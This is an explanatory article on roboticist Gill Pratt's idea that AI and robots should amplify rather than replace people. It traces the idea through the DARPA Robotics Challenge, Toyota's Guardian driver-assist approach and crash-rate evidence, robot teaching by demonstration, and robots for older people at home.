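# Gill Pratt on AI and robots that amplify people instead of replacing them

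## What Pratt means by amplifying people

Gill Pratt is a roboticist who has led the Toyota Research Institute, the carmaker's AI and robotics laboratory, since January 2016. He argues that AI and robots should increase what people can do instead of replacing them, and he calls this amplification. He applies the idea to cars that help drivers avoid crashes, robots in older people's homes, and factories where workers teach machines. Toyota also uses the terms human amplification and intelligence amplification.

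Pratt came to Toyota from academic and military robotics. According to his Toyota biography, *Dr. Gill Pratt*, he directed the Leg Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and holds patents on series elastic actuators, which put a spring between a motor and the joint it moves. His research interests included interfaces for closer collaboration between people and machines. After serving as a founding professor at Olin College of Engineering, he worked from January 2010 to August 2015 at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. There he ran the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. The contest already reflected much of what he later argued.

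### Supervised robots at DARPA

Pratt's slides, *DARPA Robotics Challenge From Trials to Finals* (2014), take the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident of March 2011 as their starting point. They quote an analysis that found moments in the first 24 hours when small differences would have kept events from spiraling out of control. A robot might have made such a difference in places too dangerous for people.

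In its call for proposals, DARPA (2012) asked for "supervised autonomy", in which a person at a distance sets the task and the robot's software works out the movements. It had three aims, each of which benefits the supervisor: non-experts should be able to control a robot, operators should have less to do, and work should continue over a slow or intermittent connection.

At the Trials in December 2013, the robots wore safety tethers, had 30 minutes for each task, and moved very slowly under close remote control. The best team, SCHAFT of Japan, still scored 27 out of 32 points, well above what the organizers had expected. Pratt then made the contest harder, as Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams, and research goals for the DRC's finale* (2014) reported. In the Finals, the robots would have one hour for all eight tasks, no tethers, and no network connection for a substantial part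 of that time. An operator can't steer a robot's joints by hand during a dropout, but a robot that has already been told to close a valve can carry on. Pratt wanted teams to build task-based interfaces so that people and robots would each contribute what they were best at. One of his slides is headed "What's Really Happening: Human-Robot Synergy". The autonomy was meant to amplify the supervisor by turning a few instructions sent over a bad link into a good deal of physical work.

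Teams divided the labor between people and robots in different ways at the Finals in June 2015. *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* (Knight, 2015) described how MIT's operators could point to an area that might contain a lever and leave the robot to plan its own actions. On the second-placed team, from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, a person took over more decisions when the robot seemed stuck or a simulation predicted trouble. Team NimbRo of the University of Bonn relied on direct control by nine people, who handled different tasks. NimbRo finished fourth and MIT seventh, with the same number of points, so more autonomy did not by itself bring a better result. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

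Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, observed 20 of the teams in their control rooms and found that balancing the operator's capabilities with the robot's was one of the features associated with better performance. This is a correlation across a small number of teams that also differed in their robots and budgets. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, drew on the teams' own reports and concluded that the operators were the source of the robots' good performance and also of many of the failures. Each of the top six teams had a major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

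Pratt acknowledged the machines' limits, telling Knight, "They're mostly just puppets." Nine people to one robot is also a poor ratio if the aim is to make people more productive.

Atkeson and colleagues also described a modest piece of software that prevented several falls. When it detected that their robot was about to push itself over, it froze the robot, which gave the remote operator time to step in. Toyota had been building machines on much the same principle since the 1890s.

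### The loom and the car

Pratt told the story of Toyota's looms at the Ride AI conference in April 2025, in the interview *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future*. Toyota began as a loom maker when Japan was poor and short of labor. Each loom needed a person to stop it when a thread broke, fix the thread and restart it. The innovation was a loom that monitored its own threads and signaled when something went wrong, so one person could mind many looms. Toyota calls the principle jidoka, or "automation with a human touch". Pratt said the loom started a tradition, which continues at Toyota, of using automation "to amplify human labor" rather than replace it.

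Toyota's own history supports this explanation. According to the company's *The Birth of Jidoka*, the power loom that Sakichi Toyoda completed in 1897 stopped when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke or ran out. A 1905 model also stopped when a lengthwise warp thread broke, and its manual listed among the advantages that one operator could run several looms. *The Birth of Jidoka* places more emphasis on the cloth than Pratt does. The stopping devices were there to prevent waste, because a loom that kept running after a thread broke produced damaged fabric.

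Jidoka also involved more than stopping a machine when something went wrong. *Jidoka isn't just about stop and fix* (2015) points out that Toyoda's later Type-G loom changed its own shuttles, which reduced the need for human intervention even during normal operation. So the tradition Pratt appeals to always included machines that took over routine human tasks, while people handled the exceptions and improved the process. Toyota still teaches that engineers must first do a job thoroughly by hand, then remove the waste from it, and only then build it into a machine.

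Pratt's other model is the car. At Ride AI he called cars "tremendous amplifiers of human ability", because a driver controls many horsepower while human muscles supply only a fraction of one. He thinks this is why driving is fun. A 2020 Toyota white paper on automated driving, with a foreword by Pratt, compares the car to legs, because it moves the driver's body when the driver presses the accelerator, but with more power.

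The two models differ in how much they leave the person to decide. A driver makes every decision, and the machine multiplies the driver's force. A loom minder makes hardly any decisions while the cloth is running well, and gains by minding more machines. Engineers call the second arrangement supervisory control, and the disaster robots were an attempt at it. Guardian, Toyota's research system in which a person drives and the machine steps in to prevent a crash, builds on the driver model. Pratt uses "amplify" for both, which makes it easy to confuse a person who does more with a person who oversees more.

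In 2020 the Toyota Research Institute gave a definition that covers either case. It defined intelligence amplification as an approach in which people and machines work together to do something better than either could alone. This is a fairly strict test of performance, since the pair has to beat the machine as well as the person. In the same announcement, the institute also gave a reason to amplify people that is unrelated to performance. Steffi Paepcke, who led its research on users, had visited older people in Japan and found that many loved to cook. She said a fully automated cooking robot might help them physically but harm them emotionally.

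### Three claims in one slogan

"Amplify, don't replace" therefore combines a technical claim, an ethical claim and an economic claim. They need different evidence, and any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

Pratt's technical claim is that people and machines have complementary skills and do better together. He made it about rescue robots in 2014 and applied it to driving at Ride AI. Human drivers have empathy, he said, and can predict what a pedestrian or another driver will do "remarkably well", a skill that automation has taken a long time to learn. The claim would be weaker if a machine did as well alone as with a person, or did better alone because the person got in the way. The DARPA contest cannot settle this, since no robot there could have done the tasks without help. Pratt also said that automated systems are now starting to learn to predict other road users,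 and Toyota wrote in its white paper of using the different skills of people and machines "in the near term". Both remarks suggest that the advantage of combining people and machines may not last.

Pratt's ethical claim is that work and helping other people give life purpose. In the 2020 announcement he appealed to ikigai, a Japanese word for what makes a life worth living, and said that people are "most fulfilled" when they have work they love and that work is of use to society. In 2023 the trade magazine ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle Engineering quoted him on "upholding the dignity of human work". At Ride AI he said that the goal was not to "sit on the couch and watch television" while a robot does everything. The claim would be weakened if people who gave up a task to a machine found as much purpose elsewhere, or if amplified jobs turned out to be duller than the old ones, but not simply by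 machines getting better. Pratt does want machines to do the dull parts of factory work, which he says can be hard on people's spirits and bodies. Somebody therefore has to decide which parts are dull, and the slogan doesn't specify who.

The economic claim is that automation should make workers more productive, not redundant. Pratt said at Ride AI that the self-stopping loom served human well-being by making people more productive. This is hard to refute as a statement of Toyota's intentions, but as a prediction it can be tested by checking whether employers keep as many workers, at comparable pay and hours, once each worker produces more. If one minder can run several looms, the same amount of cloth needs fewer minders, and jobs survive only if demand grows or the workers move to other tasks. Pratt says labor was scarce at early Toyota and is scarce in today's factories, his two main examples,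 and higher productivity threatens jobs least when labor is scarce.

### People as the robots' teachers

In 2015 a robot needed an operator to direct it through a task. Pratt now expects people to teach robots instead, which would change how robots amplify people in practice. *The architect of the DARPA Robotics Challenge On Humanoids* (2026) reproduces the headline of an IEEE Spectrum interview of 2 April 2026, "Gill Pratt Says Humanoid Robots' Moment Is Finally Here", and the introduction attributes the change to the robots' brains having caught up.

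The method is called behavior cloning, or teaching by demonstration:

1. A person performs the task through the robot, usually by remote control, while the system records what the robot's cameras and joints sense and how the robot moves.
2. The person repeats the task with variations, including slips and recoveries, and the recordings carry a description in words.
3. A learning program trains on the recordings until it can produce suitable movements from what the robot senses.
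4. The robot then does the task without the person, and adjusts as objects shift.

Pratt told the Ride AI audience that the institute had taught a robot to fold T-shirts in this way with "zero lines of code". He said the robot had learned how the person recovered from errors, so it did more than replay a path. In 2023 the institute announced a version called diffusion policy, which borrows from AI systems that generate images. The program starts with random numbers and refines them step by step into a short sequence of movements that fits what the robot currently senses. In an interview quoted in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI is developing a new method to teach robots overnight*, Pratt said that the older methods needed millions of examples and a robot would break down before it got to 10,000, but "now it seems that we need dozens."

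A robot taught one task this way tends to fail when the task or the surroundings change. To try to fix this, engineers can train a single AI model, called a large behavior model, on demonstrations of many tasks and then tune it to a new one. The institute's own researchers tested such models in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). They trained them on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including in-house demonstrations of more than 500 tasks, and compared them with models trained on a single task. The people who scored the 1,800 real-world trials did not know which model was running.

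Broad training reduced the number of demonstrations needed to teach a new task. In simulation, a tuned large behavior model matched a single-task model with less than 30% of the demonstrations. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, it beat a single-task model trained on all the demonstrations while using only 15% of them. The advantage grew when conditions changed. On 16 simulated tasks the large model had already seen in training, the tuned version was clearly better on three under normal conditions and on ten when the researchers altered the scene.

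Without tuning, the large model did about as well as the single-task models in simulation and sometimes worse on real robots. Even after tuning, its success rate on the hardest new tasks remained low. So in 2025, robots still needed people as teachers, as Pratt pictures them, to learn a new skill. But in the same results, each skill took less teaching as the models improved, and if that continues, the teacher's job will get smaller.

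Fleet learning means copying what one robot has learned to all the others. Pratt described it before he joined Toyota. In an interview with Thielman (2015), *Man behind Darpa's robotics challenge*, he imagined a household robot that comes across an object it cannot identify. It checks online whether any other robot can identify it, and if none can, it asks a person, who explains that this is a jar of oil and belongs next to the vinegar. Every robot can then use that answer. Ten years later, at Ride AI, Pratt compared this to contributing to Wikipedia, with each person adding a little wisdom that machines everywhere can use.

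One person's lesson could reach every machine of the same kind, which is the loom minder's advantage on a far larger scale. It also means that each lesson has to be taught only once. How many teachers the world then has depends on how much is left to teach and on what owners want from their robots. *Large Behavior Models and Atlas Find New Footing*, Boston Dynamics' account of its work with Pratt's institute on a humanoid robot, gives the goal as "achieving automation at scale".

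## Driving and human oversight: who should guard whom

A self-driving car that can't yet handle every road needs a person to watch it. In Ackerman's January 2017 interview *Toyota's Gill Pratt on Self-Driving Cars and the Reality of Full Autonomy*, Pratt asked "who guards whom" and suggested that the machine could guard the person instead.

Pratt saw good reasons for having the machine guard the human driver. Machines don't tire of watching the car in front, as people do. People are good at difficult situations because they can imagine what another driver is thinking. Guarding is also easier for a machine than driving, because it can stay inactive for most of a trip and has to deal only with the worst moments.

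### Guardian and Chauffeur

Toyota worked on both Guardian, which watches over the driver, and Chauffeur, which does all the driving. Pratt said at the 2017 CES, the annual technology show in Las Vegas, that the two used basically the same software to perceive the road and plan movements. Unlike Chauffeur, Guardian engaged only when needed, according to the transcript in Toyota Research Institute's *TRI CEO Dr. Gill Pratt presents at the 2017 CES* (2017). Pratt described anti-lock brakes, stability control and automatic emergency braking as early forms of Guardian.

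Chauffeur fits the scale that the engineering body SAE International uses for driving automation. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch it constantly. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather, and a Level 5 car would have no such limits. Ryan Eustice, who led the institute's work on automated driving, explained in Mobility Engineering's *As Early Autonomy Questions Roil the Industry, Toyota Hews to Driver-Enhancement Philosophy* that Guardian does not fit this scale because the levels describe how far a system relieves the driver of the task, and Guardian keeps the driver busy.

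Early tests concentrated on left turns across oncoming traffic. Radar and other sensors monitored the road while cameras inside the car tracked the driver's head and gaze, and software estimated whether the driver had noticed a hazard. In MIT Technology Review's *Toyota Tests Backseat-Driver Software That Could Take Control in Dangerous Moments*, Steven Shladover of the University of California, Berkeley, argued that if the driver and the machine each detect 99% of hazards, together they detect 99.99%, because both miss only 1% of 1%. Building a machine that reaches 99.99% alone is much harder.

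Shladover's figure depends on the driver and the machine missing different hazards, but fog can hide a hazard from both. If the machine also missed half of the hazards the driver missed, together they would detect only 99.5%. He also warned that a machine that intervenes when the driver has read the situation correctly will lose the driver's trust and could cause new kinds of accident.

### Blended envelope control

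In a 2019 CES speech, which Toyota published, Pratt described the company's method for sharing control. He took the idea from modern fighter jets, where the pilot moves the stick but does not fly the plane directly. A flight control system infers what the pilot wants from the stick's movement, then adjusts the aircraft thousands of times a second to keep it stable and within a set of safe limits, called the envelope.

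A Guardian car treats the steering wheel and pedals in the same way. Its computer compares what the driver wants with an envelope that changes from moment to moment. A jet's envelope comes mostly from the physics of the aircraft, but a car's also depends on where the road goes and what nearby cars and pedestrians are about to do, so Toyota considered it much more difficult to create. The driver feels fully in control well inside the envelope, but near the edge the computer begins to add corrections that nudge the car back towards safety.

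Pratt's "big idea" was that control never switches abruptly from one to the other. The speech included no formula, but the simplest version of such a blend would be a weighted average:

command to the car = (1 − *w*) × driver's command + *w* × computer's command

The weight *w* is zero when the car is safe and rises towards one as it nears the edge. If the driver steers 10 degrees to the left and the computer would steer 2, the wheels turn 8 degrees when *w* is 0.25. The driver may not notice any correction.

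Toyota demonstrated this on a slalom course, where a driver who clipped cones without Guardian avoided them with it. Pratt said this happened "no matter what input you give". So although the driver makes nearly all the decisions, Pratt's idea of amplification, at least in a car, includes letting the machine overrule the driver when it matters most.

The speech's main example was a crash on Interstate 80 in California. An institute test car, with a person driving and its automation switched off, recorded a three-car collision in which nobody was hurt. Engineers recreated the crash in simulation and then on a test track, using real vehicles and a soft dummy car. They found that Guardian's best option was to accelerate away from the encroaching vehicles, which might also have left the other drivers more room. The reconstruction makes it plausible that this crash was avoidable, but it doesn't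 show how often Guardian would choose well in a crash its engineers had not studied, or how often it would intervene for no reason.

Guardian has a second role, as a check on a self-driving system. Toyota planned to fit it to the e-Palette, a vehicle for ride services, so that an operator could install any company's automation and have Guardian as a backup. Pratt called this "belt-and-suspenders". Shladover's arithmetic applies here too, with the same weakness. Eustice wanted Guardian and Chauffeur to use the same software, according to Gardner Web's *Toyota Takes Multi-Pronged Approach to Autonomoy*. They would then be likely to share blind spots, so Guardian should be a better check on another company's system than on Toyota's own.

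### The over-trust paradox

The argument against having people guard machines begins with radar operators in the Second World War, who missed more signals the longer their shifts lasted. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the effect with a clock whose hand occasionally jumped two seconds instead of one. People got worse at spotting the double jumps the longer they watched, even if they never looked away. Pratt had his CES audience try it for 20 seconds and asked how they would do after two hours.

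A driver who has stopped watching also needs time to start paying attention again. At 65 miles per hour a car covers almost 100 feet a second, so to give 15 seconds' warning it must spot trouble about 1,500 feet ahead. Pratt thought this so hard to guarantee that Level 3 might prove as difficult as Level 4. A Level 2 driver may get only a second or two of warning.

Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because drivers come to rely on a machine that has not failed yet. Pratt told Ackerman that in some ways the worst case was a car that needs its driver once every 200,000 miles. Somebody who keeps each car for 100,000 miles would have to take over about once in every two cars, after years with no reason to pay attention.

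This leaves little room for error, as a rough calculation shows. A million such cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would cover 10 billion miles and hand over control 50,000 times. In *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future*, Pratt put human driving in the United States at 100 million miles between deaths and called it "incredibly good". At that rate, human drivers would have 100 deaths over 10 billion miles. If one handover in 500 were fatal, the automated cars would also have 100 deaths, even if they drove perfectly the rest of the time.

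The break-even point moves with the reliability of the car:

| Miles between handovers | Handovers a year (a million cars) | Share of fatal handovers that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 200,000 | 50,000 | 1 in 500 |
| 2,000,000 | 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The table also suggests that the paradox has a limit. When handovers become ten times rarer, each has to become ten times deadlier to cancel the benefit. A driver who is already asleep can't become much less attentive, so at some point further improvement in the car must reduce deaths. The most dangerous stage is probably an intermediate one, when drivers have stopped watching but the car still needs them fairly often. When that stage comes depends on how quickly attention fades, and Pratt's figure of 200,000 miles is an illustration rather than a measurement.

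Drivers can over-trust Guardian too. Eustice argued that it keeps them engaged because they never stop driving. But drivers who don't feel its corrections don't learn where the limit is. They may credit their own skill for always getting through the cones, and then take a bend too fast. Eustice's remedy was for the car to explain afterwards why it had intervened, or to mention a close call in which it had not. Pratt said Guardian could not guarantee there would be no crash, since a car that is boxed in has nowhere to go.

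### Crash rates with and without a driver

Blended control has no public crash record. In 2019 Pratt said Toyota would build Guardian and offer it to the whole industry. Four years later, journalists were trying the institute's work on shared control in research cars and simulators at a California racetrack, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Toyota Research Institute Showcases Latest AI-Assisted Driving Technology*. Some Toyotas on sale have a feature called Proactive Driving Assist, which brakes or steers gently before an emergency develops. Like blended control, it makes small corrections early, but it covers particular situations, such as closing on a slower car, and does not filter everything the driver does. There is no good evidence that any Toyota on sale has the full system. Cost may be one reason. Pratt called it "the number-one issue", since sensors have to be cheap enough for millions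 of private cars.

The best available test of a machine guarding a person is automatic emergency braking, the early form of Guardian that is now common. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), by PARTS, a partnership between US safety officials and 11 carmakers including Toyota, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 states. Cars with automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it, and crashes of this kind that caused moderate or worse injuries were 55% less frequent. The overall reduction grew from 44% to 53% with newer generations of the technology. The researchers knew only whether a car had the feature, not whether it was on, so the figures include any drivers who switched it off or became careless because of it.

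Other features had smaller effects. Emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists reduced injury crashes with them by only 8.5%. Systems that warn the driver and steer a drifting car back into its lane cut the number of cars running off the road by about 5%. Adding lane centering, which steers continuously, made no clear difference.

Partial automation, or Level 2, in which a person guards the machine, combines lane centering with cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2024) studied BMW and Nissan cars and found little evidence that this combination prevents more crashes than emergency features already do. Nissans equipped with it ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often than cars with no crash-avoidance features, but the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would rarely switch the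 system on, and the equipped cars were also more likely to have good headlights. These models were five to eleven years old at the time of the study, and newer systems may be better.

Of the two arrangements Pratt described in 2017, the evidence favors the one he chose, in which the machine watches over the driver. Such systems prevent many crashes of at least one common kind, while having the driver supervise the machine has yet to show a clear benefit. But a third arrangement now exists, in which nobody sits at the wheel.

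In the same 2017 speech, Pratt also said that several manufacturers would probably have Level 4 cars running in particular places within a decade. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compared about 50 million driverless miles, up to the end of 2024, with human driving in the same cities. After excluding minor scrapes that a person would not have reported to the police, the researchers found that Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in all crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few miles to study, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

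Waymo's own figures, covering 271 million driverless miles through June 2026, show 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). At the rate Pratt gives, one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than three deaths over that distance, so it is too early to compare deaths alone. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow.

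These results count against Pratt's technical claim that people and machines do better together. His main reason for keeping people at the wheel was their skill at predicting other people. Yet Waymo's cars have done especially well where that skill should matter. They had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 93% fewer with pedestrians. A car can avoid a pedestrian without understanding much about people, by driving cautiously and looking in all directions at once.

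Emergency braking, one of today's guardian features, roughly halves the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front. *Rise of the machines*, the research paper behind the IIHS announcement, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers, some of whom already had emergency braking. The two figures come from different roads and use different baselines, and a complete Guardian would do far more than brake. Even so, it would have to be much better than the features now on sale to match a driverless car on the streets where Waymo operates.

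Research outside driving had already given reason to doubt that adding a person always helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Combinations tended to outperform the person when the person was better alone, but to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI in them is now old. Typically, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Guardian reverses those roles in an emergency, which may avoid some of the losses. The pattern still matters for Pratt's argument, because the newer crash figures suggest that the machine is becoming better than the person at city driving.

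Guardian's remaining advantage is that it can be put in many more cars sooner. Pratt expected Level 4 cars to take decades to make up a significant share of US traffic, and he argued in 2019 that carmakers had a moral obligation to save as many lives as possible in the meantime. Eustice pointed out that Guardian does not need the highly detailed maps that driverless cars use. A feature that prevents half of one kind of crash in tens of millions of cars can easily save more people than much safer driverless cars in a few cities. This is a strong case for guarding drivers now, but it gets weaker as driverless cars spread. Guardian also doesn't help people who can't drive, whom Chauffeur was meant to serve.

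### Remote help and supervisory control

Driverless cars still use human help, but it now comes from outside the car, an idea Pratt doubted in 2017. When Ackerman asked what a car should do if its driver can't take over, Pratt brought up proposals to pass control to a remote driver in a call center. He said these assumed a working internet connection, no hackers and no natural disasters. Above all, they assumed that a person could suddenly become alert to an emergency and handle it, and "people are very bad at that." He did not call it impossible.

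By the IEEE Spectrum interview of April 2026, Pratt's view had changed. He credited human backup with making automated driving good enough, and proposed a similar arrangement for other robots. His argument is that today's robots have only what psychologists call system one, which is fast pattern matching, and lack system two, which is slow reasoning. The institute's summary, *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*, lists real reasoning among the remaining obstacles to useful deployment. Under supervisory control, as at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a person would supply the reasoning by setting the robot's goals or deciding the hard cases.

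The two positions can be reconciled because the person has a different job in each. Someone who must suddenly take the controls of a car at 65 miles per hour has seconds to understand the scene, while someone advising a car that has stopped in front of a blocked street can take a minute to look around. Pratt's objection about surprise applies to the first job but hardly at all to the second. How much it applies depends on whether the machine can reach a safe state by itself and wait there.

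A machine can't always stop safely. Pratt described highways in New Jersey with nowhere to pull over, and tunnels with no side lane. A humanoid robot that freezes in mid-step may fall, and one that is supporting a person's weight can't simply let go. His older worries about the network also apply to stopped machines, since a power cut could leave many of them needing help at once, with too few people to respond.

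Supervisory control also depends on the machine detecting when it needs help. Toyota's loom could do this because a broken thread is easy to detect. A robot that matches patterns quickly but can't reason may continue with the wrong task without signalling a problem, and a remote supervisor who isn't watching won't know. Pratt raised the same difficulty about Level 3 cars in 2017, when he doubted that a system could be guaranteed to recognize every situation that needed a person. If supervisors have to watch continuously to catch such errors, they will have the same trouble staying alert as the people in Mackworth's clock experiment.

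## Robots for older people: help, independence and purpose

Pratt's case for robots in older people's homes starts with the dependency ratio, which compares the number of people too young or too old to work with the number of working age. He is mainly concerned with the older group. According to official estimates for 2024, Japan had about 49 people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 15 to 64, or about two people of working age for each older person. The United States had about 28 for every 100, or about three and a half people of working age for each older person.

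In 2018 the Los Angeles Times described a Toyota chart showing that by 2050, a third fewer Japanese workers would support twice as many older people. Official projections show a roughly similar drop in workers, but an increase of only about a tenth in the number of older people, so Japan's problem is mostly a shortage of younger people. Pratt concludes that "we don't have a choice" about using machines to help.

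That claim is too strong. The Economist's *An ageing world needs more resourceful robots*, from about 2019, mentions other responses, including higher wages, more women in paid work and more migration. The ratio also counts everybody over 65 as a dependant, even those who work or care for a spouse. Pratt hopes robots will let more of them do so, which would ease the burden without changing the ratio.

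Pratt argues that loneliness and loss of purpose are both more common and worse than physical disability in old age. Population figures can't show this, because they would equally support building a robot that only lifts and washes people. The claim matters for what engineers should build because, if Pratt is right, a machine that does all the housework perfectly could leave its owner worse off.

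### From mobility to purpose

Aging was part of Pratt's job from the start. According to The Economist, when Toyota interviewed him about running the institute, it gave him the topic as a single written word, "dementia."

His early plans were mostly about moving people and things. In 2016 he spoke in Quartz's *The robots are coming—to save your life* of helping people "age in place", or grow old in their own homes. The next year he told an MIT conference that Toyota wanted to go "from mobility on the road to mobility in the home", according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Toyota Drives AI Into the Home* (2017). Robots would first clear up after meals and put away groceries for healthy older people. Later they would help frailer people bathe and get around the house.

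By September 2020, Pratt was talking about ikigai, or purpose in life. He told reporters that the institute was trying to build "a time machine" (Demaitre, 2020, *Toyota Research Institute shows service robot prototypes in virtual open house*). He meant robots that let people live, work and relate to each other as they did when they were younger. Feeling younger was also the theme of IEEE Spectrum's 2022 interview *How Robots Can Help Us Act and Feel Younger*, and Pratt returned to it in 2026.

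The old and new aims overlap, because a person who can get around the kitchen has more chances to do something worthwhile there. But they need different tests. Engineers can count the groceries a robot puts away, while to find out whether it makes its owner feel younger or more useful, they have to ask the owner, probably over months.

### Cooking for someone or helping them cook

An older woman wants to make soup for her visiting daughter. One robot could cook and serve it while she sits at the table. Another could fetch the heavy pot, open the jar, do the chopping that hurts her hands, and wash up afterwards. Only the second lets her go on cooking for her family, because she still chooses the recipe, tastes the soup and gives it to her daughter.

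Steffi Paepcke, one of the institute's researchers, saw that people who found cooking harder could lose company as well as a hobby, because they shared fewer meals. The second robot is also harder to build. It has to work close to a person who may change her mind, and it has to judge how much help she wants, which may vary from day to day.

Asking people which chores they enjoy is not enough to decide what to automate. Paepcke's team found that few older people liked cleaning, but many got exercise and a sense of accomplishment from it, according to Machine Design's *Designing Robots for Ikigai* (2020). A robot that took over the cleaning would also take away some of their daily exercise.

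### A robot that needs help

Another of Pratt's ideas is the care-receiving robot, which learns from an older person instead of helping them. The person shows the robot how to do a task, such as folding a towel the way a hospital likes it, and the robot then does the task for a stranger who needs it. Pratt hopes that helping someone this way will make the older person feel useful.

The first half uses the institute's existing method of teaching by demonstration. With fleet learning, a teacher who rarely leaves home could help many people. The second half is less certain. The teacher has to be able to use the equipment, and in 2020 the institute's own trainers wore virtual-reality headsets. She also has to believe that she is really helping. If the robot's makers already have better demonstrations of towel folding, the lesson only keeps her busy, and she may well notice. Fleet learning makes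 unneeded lessons more likely, because robots would soon need no more teachers for ordinary chores. They might need teachers for longer to learn family recipes and personal habits.

No published trial appears to have tested the whole sequence. The closest evidence comes from *Situated Participatory Design* (2023), a study in which researchers and residents of an assisted-living facility designed a robot's behavior together. One resident hoped to learn to use the robot and then teach the others, which would have given the resident a new role. The resident thought the robot "marvelous" but felt "inadequate" to deal with it, and wanted it to give instructions.

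### The ikigai studies

Researchers at Indiana University worked with members of Pratt's institute on two studies of ikigai and robots. *Finding ikigai* (Randall, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) studied Americans aged 65 and over. The researchers interviewed eight people online and nine at an assisted-living facility. They also ran two online surveys, which received 50 responses each, and 24 people answered both. The online participants watched a video of QT, a small humanoid robot that suggests activities and asks people to reflect on their day. At the facility, people spent about five minutes with QT while a researcher chose what it said.

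Many participants found meaning in their families, everyday activities and helping others, which fits Pratt's view of purpose. Seven of the nine people at the facility felt they were no longer useful to family or friends. When QT said it hoped they would take good care of it, some promised to. This is a small sign that people might enjoy being needed by a robot, but they had only just met QT. The researchers did not test whether QT gave anyone a greater sense of meaning, because that would take much longer.

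The surveys give less support to the claim that loss of purpose is widespread. On a Japanese scale of ikigai, 32 of the 50 people scored high or very high and five scored low or very low. On an American scale of meaning and purpose, their average was slightly above that of the general population. These were fairly healthy people who did paid tasks online, so the survey probably missed those who were struggling most. The results from the facility suggest that loss of usefulness may be concentrated among people who already need care.

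In *Understanding the Connection Among Ikigai, Well-Being, and Home Robot Acceptance* (2023), Randall, Kamino and colleagues repeated much of this in the Tokyo area. They interviewed 20 older people and 10 family caregivers, surveyed another 50 older people, and showed participants a video of QT. Health was the most common source of ikigai. People who rated their health higher tended to have more ikigai, but physical limitations did not correlate with it. Satisfaction with hobbies, leisure and friends was more closely related to ikigai than satisfaction with work and family roles.

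This partly supports Pratt, because it suggests that disability and loss of purpose are separate problems. But it also means that a robot that compensates for weak arms may do little for ikigai unless it helps its owner return to friends and hobbies. The people who most need a robot may also not want one. In Japan, people with the most meaning in their lives and the most satisfying leisure and friendships seemed most likely to adopt the robot. Americans who lived alone were less willing than others to have it at home. Japanese participants also expected a robot to help them in many ways before they would accept one.

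When asked what they would use QT for, 23 Americans mentioned exercise and 21 mentioned housework such as cooking and cleaning, which QT can't do.

### From the mock home to the grocery store

The robots the institute showed in 2020 were built for housework. One had two arms on a wheeled base. Another hung from a frame on the ceiling and came down to load the dishwasher, wipe surfaces and clear clutter, then folded itself out of the way. The institute tested them in a mock home in California, where engineers could rearrange the kitchen, dining area, bathroom and living space. It was also developing soft, air-filled grippers with cameras inside that tracked how an object pressed into them.

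A ceiling robot avoids clutter on the floor and suits the small homes Paepcke's team had visited in Japan. IEEE Spectrum noted that it needs no batteries, which makes it lighter and safer, and that its cameras have an excellent view. But the robot is meant to help people stay where they already live, and installing its frame is impractical in most homes not designed for it. Pratt thought builders might include such robots in new houses. He expected older people's children and grandchildren to buy robots for them, and hoped health insurers would be interested.

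All of these prototypes did chores for people. They could amplify people in Pratt's sense only indirectly, by leaving them more energy for cooking or seeing friends. Pratt told reporters that the prototypes were research models, and another executive at the institute said robots were not ready for the disorder of a home.

The institute then moved its main tests of mobile robots to a grocery store. *Demonstrating Mobile Manipulation in the Wild* (Bajracharya, Borders and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team wanted a real place it had not arranged for the robot and a task it could repeat and score. A store has about a thousand kinds of item on crowded shelves, and a shopping list makes success easy to count. Robots did much better in the team's mock store than in the real one, partly because engineers with constant access to a lab tune their software to its quirks. This could also happen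 with a mock home.

Over 18 months the team ran six tests, each a week long, at night with no customers. The robot had to collect 20 different items from a random list and return to its starting point. The team left out fresh produce, glass, refrigerated goods and anything over 4.5 kilograms. In the last test, the robot completed 35.7% of its runs. A run counted as complete if the robot tried for every item and got back, even if it dropped some. In that test it retrieved 28.9% of the items on its lists, up from 8.9% three months earlier, and took just under two minutes for each.

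The team explained that the figure was low because a run takes hundreds of actions in a row. A robot that gets each action right 99% of the time has only about a 36% chance of getting through 103 of them. When it gets stuck, a person has to help it. In a store, an engineer can do this, but in the home of someone who can't bend down, a neighbor or a paid caregiver may have to.

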